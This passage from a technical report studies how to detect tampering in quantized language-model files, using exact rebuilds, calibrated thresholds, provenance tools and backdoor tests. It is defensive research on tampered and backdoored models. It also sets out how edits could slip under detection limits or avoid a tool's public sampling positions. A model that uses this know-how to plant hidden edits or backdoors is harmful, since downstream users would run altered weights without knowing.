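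Disabling contraction appears to have almost no effect on perplexity. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in Q4_K_M, perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose 0.06%, from 10.744 with contraction to 10.750 without it. The difference of 0.006 has a standard error of 0.005, so it could easily be chance. Liu and Tsai measured this for only one model and one quantization type.

### An older release that never matched

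The Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B was the only failure on both machines. bartowski made it with llama.cpp release b3772, which compiles the quantization code for the processor in the machine that builds it. A rebuild may therefore need the same processor features and compiler settings that the publisher used.

Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and contraction setting. The best matched 170 of the 339 tensors. The others matched 141, which is the number of tensors that llama.cpp would leave unquantized in this model: two norms and three biases in each of 28 layers, plus a final norm. Those builds probably reproduced none of the quantized tensors.

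Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller model made with the same release, gave a similar result. Four untampered rebuilds from the same source file, importance matrix and release produced three different files, none of which matched the published one. A mismatch with an older file is therefore weak evidence of tampering, even when the examiner has tried several builds. Deciding how large a mismatch to accept requires experiments with known edits.

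The conversion before quantization was easier to reproduce. This 1.5B model is the one for which Liu and Tsai matched the publisher's full-precision GGUF file, in two separate runs. They pinned the checkpoint revision and used the converter version that bartowski had named.

They checked the conversion only for that repository, and they could not rebuild its Q4_K_M file. For the Qwen3.5 and Granite files, they reproduced the quantization but did not check the conversion. They therefore never reproduced a Q4_K_M file all the way from the developer's checkpoint. Nothing suggests that either step would fail for a recent release, but an examiner who wants to verify the full chain has to run both.

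### Recomputing the importance matrix

All of these rebuilds used bartowski's importance matrix wherever the original file was made with one. An examiner might prefer to make a new matrix from the declared sample text, which would also confirm that bartowski's came from that text.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the published importance matrix for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the stated release, the publisher's full-precision file and the sample text linked from the model card. Their matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, with matching token counts, but none of the sets of importance values was bit-identical. The values typically differed by about 0.0055%.

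Each importance value is a sum over many tokens, and floating-point sums depend on the order of addition because the computer rounds after each addition. The x86 and arm64 results also differed from each other by about 0.0022%. Disabling contraction on arm64 made no difference. bartowski may have used hardware or software that adds the values in yet another order, possibly a GPU, but Liu and Tsai did not test one.

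These tiny differences were enough to keep the rebuild from matching the published file. When they quantized the model with their own matrix, keeping everything else the same, 141 of the 335 tensors changed, almost as many as the 142 that differed from the published file when they left contraction on in the arm64 build.

Counting changed hashes exaggerates how much of the model changed. A tensor with a million weights has about 4,000 superblocks, and changing the scale of any one changes the whole tensor's hash. An examiner therefore needs the publisher's actual matrix, with a hash to identify it. The sample text is still useful because a recomputed matrix that agrees to within 0.01% is good evidence that the published one came from the declared text, but this comparison is inexact and could miss small deliberate changes to the matrix.

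### What 198 popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see how often an outsider could attempt such a rebuild. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each, they chose one representative file, preferring Q4_K_M, and downloaded only its header. They also searched all 198 model cards for build details.

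| What the survey found | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Full record of the build environment | 0 |
| llama.cpp release named on the card | 19 |
| Full-precision GGUF file in the repository, with any known importance matrix available | 111 |
| The same, but also counting full-precision weights in the declared parent's repository | 148 |

By their definition, a file is independently verifiable only if an outsider can obtain the source weights and importance matrix and learn the software version and build environment. None of the 198 repositories met all these conditions. Of the 19 model cards that named a release, 18 used the standard templates of two publishers. One card gave some build flags, and another 60 mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but for running the model, not quantizing it.

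Part of the reason no file passed is that GGUF has no standard field for the compiler, processor or contraction setting, so the metadata alone could not have been enough. Publishers could have put this information on the model card, but none in the survey did so fully.

An examiner can still rebuild some of these files by guessing the missing settings until the rebuilt file's hash matches the published one. The 198 representative files include the three Qwen3.5 Q4_K_M files from the trial, which matched on x86 with default build settings, so at least 3 of the 198 are reproducible. The true number could be much higher, but finding it would require trying to rebuild every file whose sources are available.

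Of the 198 files, 154 use a k-quant or i-quant type, for which different builds are likely to give different bytes. The missing environment may not matter for some of the other files, 23 of which are Q8_0 or Q4_0. In the trial, the build affected Q8_0 files only in blocks of zeros, but Liu and Tsai did not test Q4_0 with an importance matrix.

The count of 148 obtainable sources is probably too high. For files made from fine-tuned models, the survey counted the parent model's public weights as the source, even though the fine-tuned weights may be unavailable. It also assumed that files with no record of an importance matrix were made without one, but publishers can hide that record.

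What the zero does establish is that an examiner cannot rely on disclosure to explain a mismatch.

### Checking a sample instead of the whole file

An examiner might try to save work by rebuilding only some superblocks. K-quants make this possible because llama.cpp quantizes each superblock separately. Suppose a file has N superblocks, someone has altered m of them, and the examiner checks k at random. The chance of finding at least one altered superblock is

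P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k superblocks from N. The approximation holds when k is a small share of N.

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks of 256 weights. If 100 are altered, checking 10,000 gives km/N = 0.037, so the chance of catching the edit is only 3.6%. For a 95% chance, e^(−km/N) must fall to 0.05, which means that km/N must be about 3.0. The examiner then needs

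k = 3.0 × 27,000,000 / 100 ≈ 810,000

superblocks, or 3% of the model. The next table uses the exact formula for other numbers of altered superblocks.

| Altered superblocks | Superblocks to check for a 95% chance | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 million | 95% |
| 10 | 7 million | 26% |
| 100 | 0.8 million | 3% |
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 0.03% |

Random checks work well against widespread changes but poorly against small edits. Checking only 3% of the superblocks also reduces the download by less than 97%, because each superblock needs a proof. Liu and Tsai consider a scheme in which the publisher commits to every superblock through a tree of hashes, so that a user can verify individual superblocks without downloading the whole file. Each proof contains about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, which adds up to 0.65 GB for 810,000 superblocks. Sharing hashes between proofs would make this a few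 times smaller. But if the source file has only a single hash, the examiner must still download all 14 GB to confirm that the weights are genuine.

Liu and Tsai therefore recommend rebuilding the whole file whenever an exact match is possible. The formula also assumes that unedited superblocks always match. If the build settings differ, some unedited superblocks won't match, so one mismatch no longer proves an edit.

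### Recording the inputs

A publisher can prevent most of these problems by signing a manifest, a short list of everything that went into the conversion. For a GGUF file, Liu and Tsai would include:

- a hash of the full-precision weights
- the per-tensor recipe
- a hash of the exact importance matrix
- the llama.cpp release, processor type and contraction setting
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

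Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Users could then look up the results instead of rebuilding the file themselves. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an edit, provided the declared settings produce the same bytes on every rebuilder's machine.

Existing standards cover only parts of this list. A draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force includes hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. The program's hash identifies it but does not help someone on another type of processor compile an equivalent version. None of the standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires a publisher to tie the importance matrix to the file made with it. SLSA, a general format for recording how software was built, has fields that could hold all the inputs but does not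 require these particular inputs.

ggufpacker, an open-source tool, already does much of this for new files. It packages the quantization inputs as a recipe, rebuilds the file on different machines and publishes an attestation when the results agree bit for bit. Like any rebuild, this leaves open whether the source model and the importance matrix are safe.

The ggufpacker project reports that, for files made before the compiler fix, Q8_0 versions rebuild exactly but most k-quants need a correction, a small file containing the remaining differences. ggufpacker does not attest files that need a correction, which is sensible because a correction could contain a deliberate edit as easily as a rounding difference.

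The developer of ggufpacker proposed the fix to llama.cpp in July 2026 as pull request 25353, which would disable contraction for the quantization code by default. Liu and Tsai list it as still open in September 2026. The quantization code is part of the ggml library. The summary of ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* mentions removed functions, support for an 8-bit format and faster performance, but not reproducible quantization. A summary could easily omit such a small change, so an examiner should check the build settings of the release in question. Publishers can set the flag themselves without waiting for a merge. Merging the change would not help with files that already exist.

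GPTQ and AWQ may need a different solution because they usually run on GPUs, where the order of calculations can vary. Liu and Tsai did not test either method, but they suggest that special hardware could sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The user would then have to trust the hardware and the approved program, without an independent rebuild as a check.

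## Experiments with inserted edits, and the thresholds they support

When a rebuild does not match the published file, the examiner must decide how much difference to accept. The tolerance threshold is the largest difference the examiner accepts as honest. The detection floor is the smallest amount of editing that a test can distinguish from honest variation. Researchers cannot determine either number from published files alone, because nobody knows for certain which files contain edits. They therefore make honest copies, plant edits in some of them and check which ones a test picks out.

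### Planting edits in a 1.5B model

Liu and Tsai ran this experiment mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the quantization types Q4_K, Q5_K, Q6_K and IQ4_XS. Their reference was the file that both their machines produce when floating-point contraction is off. They compared it with an untampered rebuild from the Mac's default build, which differs only in how the compiler handles rounding, and with tampered copies of that rebuild.

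To make a tampered copy, the researchers picked weights at random and moved each one's code by one quantization step. The smallest edit changed 0.002% of the weights. They repeated each edit size with five random seeds, so that each run changed different weights. The setup imitates a dishonest publisher whose computer differs from the examiner's, so the file contains both deliberate edits and unintended differences between the computers' results. The examiner sees only the total.

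In the Q4_K_M file, the compiler difference changed 0.22% of the weights, by a median of 0.014 standard deviations. A one-step edit moves a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as far. The ratio is larger for Q5_K, where the median shift without an edit is 0.0017 and an edit moves a weight by 0.13.

Most shifts not caused by an edit are small because a slightly different scale changes a block's weights a little without changing their codes. In a minority of cases, the code changes too. One in a hundred of the affected Q4_K weights moves by 0.26 or more, about as much as a one-step edit would move it. A single large shift therefore does not prove that a weight was edited, and the examiner has to count the large shifts.

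### Three statistics

Liu and Tsai scored each file in three ways:

- The per-tensor tail is the share of a tensor's weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.
- The pooled tail is the same share across the whole model.
- The maximum is the largest shift of any weight in the model.

The cutoff of 0.1 lies between the typical honest shift and the typical Q4_K edit, so the two tails exclude most compiler noise and include nearly every edit. The per-tensor tail is better at finding edits concentrated in one place. For example, 10,000 edits are 0.5% of a tensor with two million weights, but only about 0.001% of a model with 1.1 billion. The maximum is meant to detect a handful of large edits, which barely change either tail.

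The per-tensor floor is the smallest dose that gave an AUC of at least 0.99 with every seed. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered tensor scores higher than a randomly chosen untampered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Each type had 165 to 197 tensors.

| Type | Median one-step edit, in standard deviations | Honest weights beyond the cutoff | Per-tensor detection floor |
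|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.27 | 0.018% | 0.02% of weights |
| Q5_K | 0.13 | At most 0.002% | 0.005% |
| Q6_K | 0.06 | At most 0.002% | 0.05% |
| IQ4_XS | Varies, because its values are unevenly spaced | At most 0.002% | 0.005% |

In a Q4_K tensor with ten million weights, quantization alone shifts about 1,800 weights by more than the cutoff. Editing 0.02% of the weights adds about 2,000 more, roughly doubling the count.

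At the next dose above each floor, a threshold that flagged 1% of untampered tensors caught every tampered one. In a model with 197 tensors, that threshold would flag about two untampered tensors, so a single flag justifies a closer look but is not enough to accuse anyone of tampering.

### When the build environment is unknown

These floors assume that the examiner knows the llama.cpp release and that, apart from any edit, the files differ only because of contraction. Other pairs of unedited Q4_K files differ much more.

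| Honest Q4_K files compared | Weights beyond the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Mac builds with and without contraction | 0.018% |
| Mac builds, using an importance matrix | 0.034% |
| x86 build compiled for its own processor, against the reference | 0.13% to 0.19% |
| Published 1.5B file, against a rebuild with the same older release | 0.13% |

The last row rests on the assumption that the published file contains no inserted edits. The row's value is within the x86 range, so it does not look suspicious. Across these pairs, the per-tensor floor rises from 0.02% to 0.1%.

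An examiner who does not know how the publisher built the file has to allow for the noisiest plausible pair. Liu and Tsai took the five pairs with a known release and set the limit for the pooled tail at 0.19%, the largest value among them without tampering. The published file passed, and every model with at least 0.2% of its weights edited failed, in every pair and with every seed.

A limit of 0.19% leaves room for many edits. The model has about 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K. If honest differences account for only 0.018% of them, edits can change another 0.172%, or about 1.9 million weights, before the total reaches the limit. Liu and Tsai round this to two million. The number of possible edits falls to about 200,000 if the examiner knows which two environments are involved but cannot reproduce the publisher's environment. An examiner who can reproduce it can detect even a single edit by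 comparing hashes.

The figure of two million applies to the pooled tail used alone. Some blocks have such large steps that even a one-step edit stands out. In another of their tests, the largest shift from randomly placed edits was between 2.4 and 7.1 standard deviations, while in files without inserted edits it never exceeded 2.36. Checking the largest shift would therefore probably catch two million randomly placed edits, but someone editing deliberately has no reason to place them randomly.

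### Few edits, and edits that escaped

Moving one weight's code to its farthest possible value produced a maximum of 2.40 to 2.52, above the honest limit of 2.36 for every seed and pair. Five such edits produced a maximum of at least 2.57. The smallest margin for a single edit was under 2% of the limit. The largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size, so an honest rebuild of a bigger model, or one from a sixth environment, could exceed 2.36.

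Some low-magnitude edits escaped all three statistics. A targeted edit also escaped all three.

For that reason, Liu and Tsai use the statistics to describe honest variation and rely on exact rebuilds for security. The measured floors are also far above what a skilled attacker may need. Liu and Tsai cite a separate study that jailbroke models (got past their safety training) with at most 25 chosen bit flips, whereas a floor of 0.02% in a model with 1.1 billion weights is 220,000 weights.

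For k-quants, the nearest-code check described earlier, which rounds the source weights using the published file's scales, could restore much of this lost sensitivity. It should reproduce the published codes regardless of how the compiler affected the scale search, so each code changed afterwards would show up as a mismatch, however small the change and however many legitimate build differences surround it. Liu and Tsai did not test this check, and it cannot reveal altered scales. Still, it suggests that much of the room to hide two million edits comes from comparing dequantized weights with a rebuild from the wrong environment, and would shrink if the examiner used more of the file's contents.

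### Setting a limit from honest rebuilds

Calibration means choosing the limit by measuring honest files. For a quantized checkpoint it takes six steps:

1. Fix the quantization type and the per-tensor recipe.
2. List the environments that could have produced the file, including releases, processors, compilers and importance matrices.
3. Quantize the claimed base in each environment and calculate the chosen statistics against a reference rebuild.
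4. Set each limit at or above the largest honest value.
5. Plant edits of known size in the honest rebuilds, and find the smallest dose that exceeds a limit. That dose is the detection floor.
6. Try the limits on honest files that played no part in setting them.

The last step matters because a limit set at the largest honest value cannot flag any of the files used to set it. Suppose an examiner calibrates on n honest pairs and then meets another pair of the same kind. Each of the n + 1 pairs is equally likely to have the largest value, so the chance of a false alarm is

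P(false alarm) = 1/(n + 1)

With five pairs, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Reducing it to 1% would take 99 pairs, and pairs that share a machine or a release count for less than independent ones. Liu and Tsai had only one file left for the last step, and it passed. This is encouraging, but a limit with a high false-alarm rate would usually pass one honest file too.

The cutoff seems to matter less. Repeating the analysis with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.2 standard deviations changed the pooled limit to 0.41% and 0.08%, respectively, but the environment pairs kept the same order and no honest file failed.

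Honest references also have to match the suspect file in ways unrelated to quantization, such as length of training. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a test for backdoored fine-tunes of Qwen3 models. The test measures how far the distribution of values in each tensor has moved from the base, then compares that with the movement in a harmless fine-tune. After equal numbers of training steps, the backdoored checkpoints had moved 1.25 to 1.95 times as far as the harmless one. The ratio of 1.25 came from the 8B model and fell below the proposed threshold, so detection on that model depended on a different test, which examined the model's internal activity. If the harmless reference had trained for less time than the suspect, an examiner could mistake some of the effect of the extra training for a backdoor.

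### Why a limit does not carry over to another format

A useful limit depends on the size of one quantization step and the amount of variation between unedited files, both of which differ by format. Applying the Q4_K limit of 0.19% to a Q5_K file would allow at least 95 times the variation measured between unedited Q5_K files, and 38 times the Q5_K detection floor. A limit of 0.005% would reject an unedited Q4_K file, because 0.018% of weights exceed the cutoff even in the Q4_K pair with the least variation.

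Q6_K's honest variation is as low as Q5_K's, but its floor is ten times as high because a typical Q6_K step is 0.06 standard deviations, below the cutoff of 0.1. The tail statistics therefore miss most one-step edits and count only those in blocks with larger steps. A lower cutoff would count more of them, but the examiner would have to remeasure the honest variation at that cutoff.

The statistics are hardly needed for Q8_0. One step is about 0.02 standard deviations, so a weight would have to move about five steps to count. But recent releases gave the same dequantized Q8_0 weights on both machines, so the sensible tolerance for them is zero.

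Most published files mix several types that need different cutoffs, but a pooled share combines them. The share of bytes that differed between builds was also larger for the 14B model than for the 1.5B model, so a limit calibrated on the smaller model may be too strict for the larger one.

The gap between the effects of tampering and those of floating-point error can be far wider when nothing is quantized. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes auditing fine-tuning by having protected hardware repeat parts of the provider's computation. In this setup, meaningful tampering with the parameters changed the result by several orders of magnitude more than floating-point error did. Quantization narrows the gap because it can turn a difference in the last digit into a full quantization step.

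### Error bounds in a proposed standard

An examiner could skip rebuilding and check only whether the rounding errors are as small as they should be. Sharif (2026) proposes this in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, as part of a chain of signed records from a model's training data to its outputs. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it. Version 00 dates from March 2026 and expired on 2 October. Liu and Tsai cite a version 01 dated 26 August.

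In version 00, whoever quantizes a model signs a record that lists, for each layer, hashes of the source and quantized weights, the largest absolute error and the mean squared error. Sharif recommends that software set a maximum acceptable error for each quantization method and reject models that exceed it, but he gives no values for these thresholds. He notes that unusually high errors in particular layers may indicate tampering during quantization.

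There is a reasonable case for such bounds. Anyone with the base and the quantized file can calculate the errors in minutes, without the publisher's compiler, importance matrix or processor. Listing the errors by layer helps locate a problem. The bounds would also catch gross faults, such as a corrupted tensor or a layer that someone has scaled up.

Small edits are another matter. Honest rounding errors have a mean square of about Δ²/12, where Δ is the step. Moving a code by one step changes an error e to e + Δ or e − Δ. If the direction is random, this adds Δ² to the mean square of the edited weights. When a fraction f of the weights is edited, the mean squared error becomes

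Δ²/12 + fΔ² = (Δ²/12) × (1 + 12f)

The root-mean-square error therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + 12f). It reaches a threshold set 5% above its expected value when 1 + 12f = 1.05² = 1.1025, or f ≈ 0.0085. The table applies the same formula to other thresholds.

| Slack in root-mean-square error | Share of weights that can move one step | Edits in 1.1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 1.8 million |
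| 5% | 0.85% | 9.4 million |
| 10% | 1.75% | 19 million |

A threshold with 5% slack thus admits more than four times as many edits as the pooled tail did with an unknown build environment. It would admit even more if each edit moved a weight to its second-nearest value instead of in a random direction. The added mean square would then be only Δ²/2, and the threshold would admit edits to about 1.7% of the weights.

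Tightening the slack to 1% would bring the result close to the pooled tail's, but some honestly produced files may exceed that limit. In the earlier eight-weight example, searching for a better scale lowered the root-mean-square error by 11%. Such differences average out over a whole layer, but whether a publisher used an importance matrix, and which one, could still change a layer's error by more than 1%. Choosing the slack responsibly requires the calibration described above.

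Recording a layer's largest absolute error can still miss an edit, because the block with the largest quantization step sets the maximum rounding error for the whole layer. If that step is five times the typical one, rounding alone can produce an error of up to 2.5 typical steps. A one-step edit in a typical block produces an error of at most 1.5 typical steps, so the layer's maximum stays the same.

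Dividing each error by its own block's step would work much better. In a k-quant, the rounding error is then at most 0.5, except at the ends of the range, and moving a code by one step takes the error above 0.5. A record could list the share of weights with errors above 0.5 with almost no extra work. The examiner would have to recalculate that share from the two files, because a dishonest publisher can sign any number.

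The sample record in version 00 shows why recalculation matters. It gives a layer's largest absolute error as 0.0012 and its mean squared error as 0.00003. No set of weights could produce both figures, because the mean of the squares cannot exceed the largest square, which is 0.00000144. The figures are presumably placeholders, but software that only checks signatures and compares each number with a threshold could accept an impossible record like this one.

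Sharif also wants the record to address models that become harmful only after quantization. Error bounds cannot detect these models, because their rounding errors are within the normal range.

### Effective rank under injected noise

Some tests don't need a claimed base. One informal example uses effective rank, which measures how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its singular values. Training tends to concentrate the strength in some directions, and random noise spreads it out again, so adding noise should raise the effective rank.

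An anonymous forum user tried this on six open models with about 3 to 8 billion weights. The effective rank of Gemma-7B rose from 362.2 to 398.3 with 5% noise and to 412.2 with 100% noise. At the same noise levels, Falcon-7B's rose only from 402.1 to 411.0 and then 411.9. The measure seems to reach a ceiling near 412, since Mistral-7B scored 412.0 with 5% noise and 411.8 with 20%. The figures therefore do not quite support the user's conclusion that the signal rises steadily with the amount of noise.

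A single threshold also wouldn't work for every model, because untouched Falcon scores 402.1, higher than Gemma with 5% noise. An examiner would need the untouched model for comparison, and could then simply subtract one from the other.

This is much weaker evidence than the GGUF experiment. The user did not publish the method in detail, and the results include no repeated runs, false-alarm rates or untampered quantized copies. The lack of quantized copies matters most. If "5% noise" means noise with 5% of the weights' standard deviation, ordinary Q4_K rounding adds more, at about 8%, so an untampered 4-bit file might well look more tampered with than the tampered models did. Random noise is also a poor substitute for a deliberate edit, which usually has a pattern or changes few weights.

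### GPTQ and AWQ have no measured floor

No one appears to have published a detection floor for edits to GPTQ or AWQ weights. Liu and Tsai left both methods out of their experiments. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) addresses a related problem, testing whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. It includes plain 4-bit rounding among the substitutions it measured but lists GPTQ and AWQ as not measured.

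In at least one measurement, honest GPTQ runs differed far more than honest GGUF conversions do. *SHq* (2026) reports repeated quantization of Qwen3-8B to 3 bits, using GPTQ with a specially fitted set of allowed values. Running it on a different type of GPU changed 41% to 42% of the weights. Halving the width of the batches in which GPTQ applies its corrections had the same effect, although it only changes the order of some additions. The corresponding figure for contraction in a Q4_K_M file was 0.22%.

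The difference arises because GPTQ adjusts later weights to correct for earlier rounding errors, so one code that flips early in a row changes the value of every later weight in that row before it is rounded. In k-quants, a change in the scale search affects only one superblock.

Honest runs could differ by about one percentage point, which is 80 million weights in an 8-billion-weight model, so a count of changed weights is nearly useless. The model's predictions changed far less than its weights. By a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, most of the reruns were 1.2% to 1.6% closer to the full-precision model's predictions than the original run was. One was about 5% farther away, which could be chance.

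In the same experiment, GPTQ gave identical results when the GPU type and settings stayed the same, though this was found in only one configuration. This suggests that a better approach is to rebuild the checkpoint exactly, which might be possible if the publisher recorded the GPU type, batch width, software version and sample text.

*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) proves a bound for GPTQ that can serve as a tolerance on a layer's output, but not on individual weights. If no weight is clipped, the squared output error for each row is at most a quarter of a weighted sum of the squared steps. The weighting depends on the layer's inputs on the sample text and the order of the columns. An examiner who has both could calculate the bound and reject a file whose error exceeds it.

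Many edits could pass such a test. When the steps are small, the expected squared error is a third of the bound, so an edit could roughly triple the squared error in a typical row without exceeding the bound. An edit that hardly affects the output on the sample text would add almost nothing to the error.

AWQ should be easier to calibrate. Once the examiner has undone the channel scaling, the half-step rule applies to all but the clipped weights. The main uncertainty is the search for the scaling power α. If two values of α give nearly equal results, a small arithmetic difference could change which one the search selects, and that would change every scale in the layer. How often this happens is unknown, and an examiner would have to measure it before setting any limit.

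A publisher can also build an exact check into the weights, so that anyone with a secret key can detect later changes to the file without setting a tolerance. *SILK* (2026) describes a method that uses the key to calculate check values and stores them in the lowest bits of some of the codes. When the method used fixed bit positions in TinyLlama, a small language model, perplexity rose by 29.5%. Choosing the least harmful bits cut the increase to 0.45%, and letting GPTQ compensate for the changed bits cut it to 0.07%.

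The check protects the file only after the publisher adds it, so it cannot reveal an edit the publisher made earlier. It also introduces a legitimate difference between the published file and an ordinary GPTQ rebuild, which would not contain the altered bits. If GPTQ can compensate for deliberate one-step changes with a 0.07% increase in perplexity, a normal perplexity score is poor evidence that nobody has changed the codes.

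## Tests on published models with documented parents

Liu and Tsai knew which base their test files came from. An examiner of a third-party checkpoint usually has only the publisher's claim about its base, and a residual means little until someone has checked that claim. Several groups have tested ways to check it on published models with declared or documented parents. None of them inserted a malicious edit, so their results show how reliably a test identifies a parent and how quantization and merging change its score, but not how much tampering it would catch.

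### How modelDNA samples a model

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to identify a parent without downloading either model in full. From each weight matrix, the tool reads 32 runs of 16,384 neighbouring weights, about half a million in total. A fixed seed, the matrix's role and its layer number determine where the runs start. The tool therefore samples any two matrices of the same shape and role at the same positions, even if their tensor names differ. Sampling a model with seven billion weights takes about two minutes and downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB.

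A sample of half a million weights is enough for an overall score, because the cosine similarity between samples from two unrelated matrices should fall within a few thousandths of zero. But the sample covers only 3% of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, and the code and seed are public, so anyone can calculate which weights the tool will read and edit only the others. The tool would miss such an edit, though it would still detect the model's parentage, which shows in nearly every weight.

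The tool combines four signals.

| Signal | What the tool compares | What the signal should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Spread curves | How the standard deviation of each type of matrix varies from layer to layer | Fine-tuning and further pretraining |
| Short vectors | Norm weights and biases, read in full | Heavy further training |
| Weight samples | Cosine similarity of the sampled weights | Ordinary fine-tuning |
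| Spectra | The 32 largest singular values of matrices in every fourth layer | Reordering or rotating the weights |

Comparing spectra helps detect disguised copies. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reordered the internal dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B without changing its function. The reordered model's cosine similarity to the original fell to 0.04, about what an unrelated model would score. Singular values do not depend on the order of rows and columns, so they still match after reordering.

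The spread curves at issue in the Pangu dispute may be more alike across unrelated models than Bin Adil and Aamir assume when they put the correlation for unrelated pairs at 0.3 to 0.7. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, calculated a very similar correlation for 27 pairs of independently trained models and got values from 0.48 to 0.96. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored above the 0.927 reported for Pangu. The two groups may process the curves differently, but a high correlation between spread curves is weak evidence of copying on its own.

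A logistic formula turns the four signals into a probability that one model derives from the other. If a signal is missing, the tool fills in the average for unrelated pairs, which lowers the probability. A candidate parent needs a probability of at least 0.90 to count as a match. The tool returns one of eight verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage (for heavier retraining), likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, or insufficient evidence. It returns "same family but unresolved" when the highest probability is between 0.50 and 0.90, or when two matches in one family are nearly tied.

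### Thirteen models and 107 wrong parents

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 published models from six families. They identified each model's parent from technical reports, release notes and model cards from the organisations that trained the models. They could not use the parent field on Hugging Face because the tool is meant to check that field. The set includes community fine-tunes such as Zephyr-7B, official chat versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, and CodeLlama-7B, which was retrained much more heavily.

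The tool compared each of the 15 models with eight candidate bases. Thirteen of the models counted towards the score, and the tool ranked the documented parent first for all 13. The researchers also assembled 107 pairs of models from different families, and none reached a probability of 0.90. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, for Gemma's official chat version, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.660.

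These results are good, but the sample is small. The 107 pairs reuse the same 21 models, so they are not independent. Even if they were, zero errors would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, one scan against the tool's full database of 37 bases would produce about one false match. Thirteen correct answers out of 13 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%.

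Bin Adil and Aamir make much the same point. They read the perfect score as "no errors at this scale" and had planned for 300 pairs. They also trust the rankings and verdicts more than the probabilities, because they fitted the formula to artificial models. However, they wrongly describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty, when the highest-scoring wrong parent falls inside it at 0.660. A user who scanned that pair could have got "same family but unresolved" for two models from different families.

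The 107 pairs leave out wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral-7B version 0.3 for a fine-tune of version 0.1. This exclusion is reasonable because those models are related. But for someone checking a claimed base, a neighbouring release is one of the likelier mistakes, and the false-positive figure does not cover it.

The other two models were cases the tool could not handle, and the researchers scored them separately. One was SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers had enlarged from 32 layers to 48. The tool returned "no match" and reported the different number of layers. A reader who saw only the verdict could take SOLAR for an independent model. The other was a GPTQ copy. The tool gave no result for its packed 4-bit tensors but still ranked the true parent first, using the signals it could calculate. This is encouraging for identifying the parent, but the tool left most of the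 weights unexamined.

### Why a high score cannot clear a file

Two of the tool's measurements show that a high cosine similarity is weak evidence about whether a model has been edited. A Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent (and 0.003 against an unrelated model), while Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, scored even higher against its own parent, at 0.9998.

The earlier formula for cosine similarity can be turned around to give the relative size of the difference:

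r = √(1/c² − 1)

where c is the cosine similarity. For 0.998, r is 0.063, or about 6% of the length of the parent's weights. For 0.9998, it is 0.020, or 2%. The copy that nobody had retrained was three times as far from its parent as the one that somebody had.

Both scores identify the parent beyond reasonable doubt, but neither rules out fine-tuning. By the earlier calculation, 4-bit rounding would almost completely hide a fine-tune as light as Nous-Hermes.

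The tool also mislabels models for the same reason. It calls a model a quantized copy if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.999 and the two files use different number types. It gave that label to Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune, because Nous-Hermes uses BF16 and its parent uses F16. A 4-bit copy of an unmodified base falls below 0.999, so the tool labels it a fine-tune, with a note that it may be a quantized copy. Bin Adil and Aamir conclude that telling fine-tunes from quantized copies requires a test on the differences themselves instead of a cutoff on the similarity score.

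A more sensitive score does not solve the problem by itself. Chen and colleagues designed a score called subspace alignment to distinguish closely related models. It takes the 256 strongest singular directions of each matrix in both models and measures how far the two sets have rotated apart, with a score of 1 meaning no rotation. It then averages the worst-matched directions in the worst-matched layers, so a small local change can lower the score sharply.

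| Model, compared with its base | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B quantized to 8 bits | 0.947 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the official chat version | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5-7B quantized to 4 bits | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.208 |

Quantization to 8 bits has less effect than any of the training in the table, but quantization to 4 bits rotates the directions further than the training that turned Qwen2.5-7B into a chat model. An examiner who knew only the scores of full-precision fine-tunes would conclude that the 4-bit copy had been heavily retrained. Comparing it with a copy of the base that had only been quantized would avoid that mistake. The researchers' coarser score, which compares the overall strength of matrices from layer to layer, stayed at 1.000 for both quantized copies,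 so it confirmed the parent but did not detect the quantization.

### Which model came first

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two related checkpoints is the parent. This matters if a publisher names a sibling or a descendant as the base. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify the parent using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

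Suppose a parent has two fine-tunes, a child with task vector u and a witness with task vector v. Seen from the parent, the directions to the two fine-tunes are u and v, which are usually almost unrelated. Seen from the child, the direction to the parent is −u and the direction to the witness is v − u. Both lead back through the child's own changes, so they partly agree. If ρ is the cosine similarity of u and v, and λ is the length of u divided by the length of v, then

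score from the parent = ρ

score from the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

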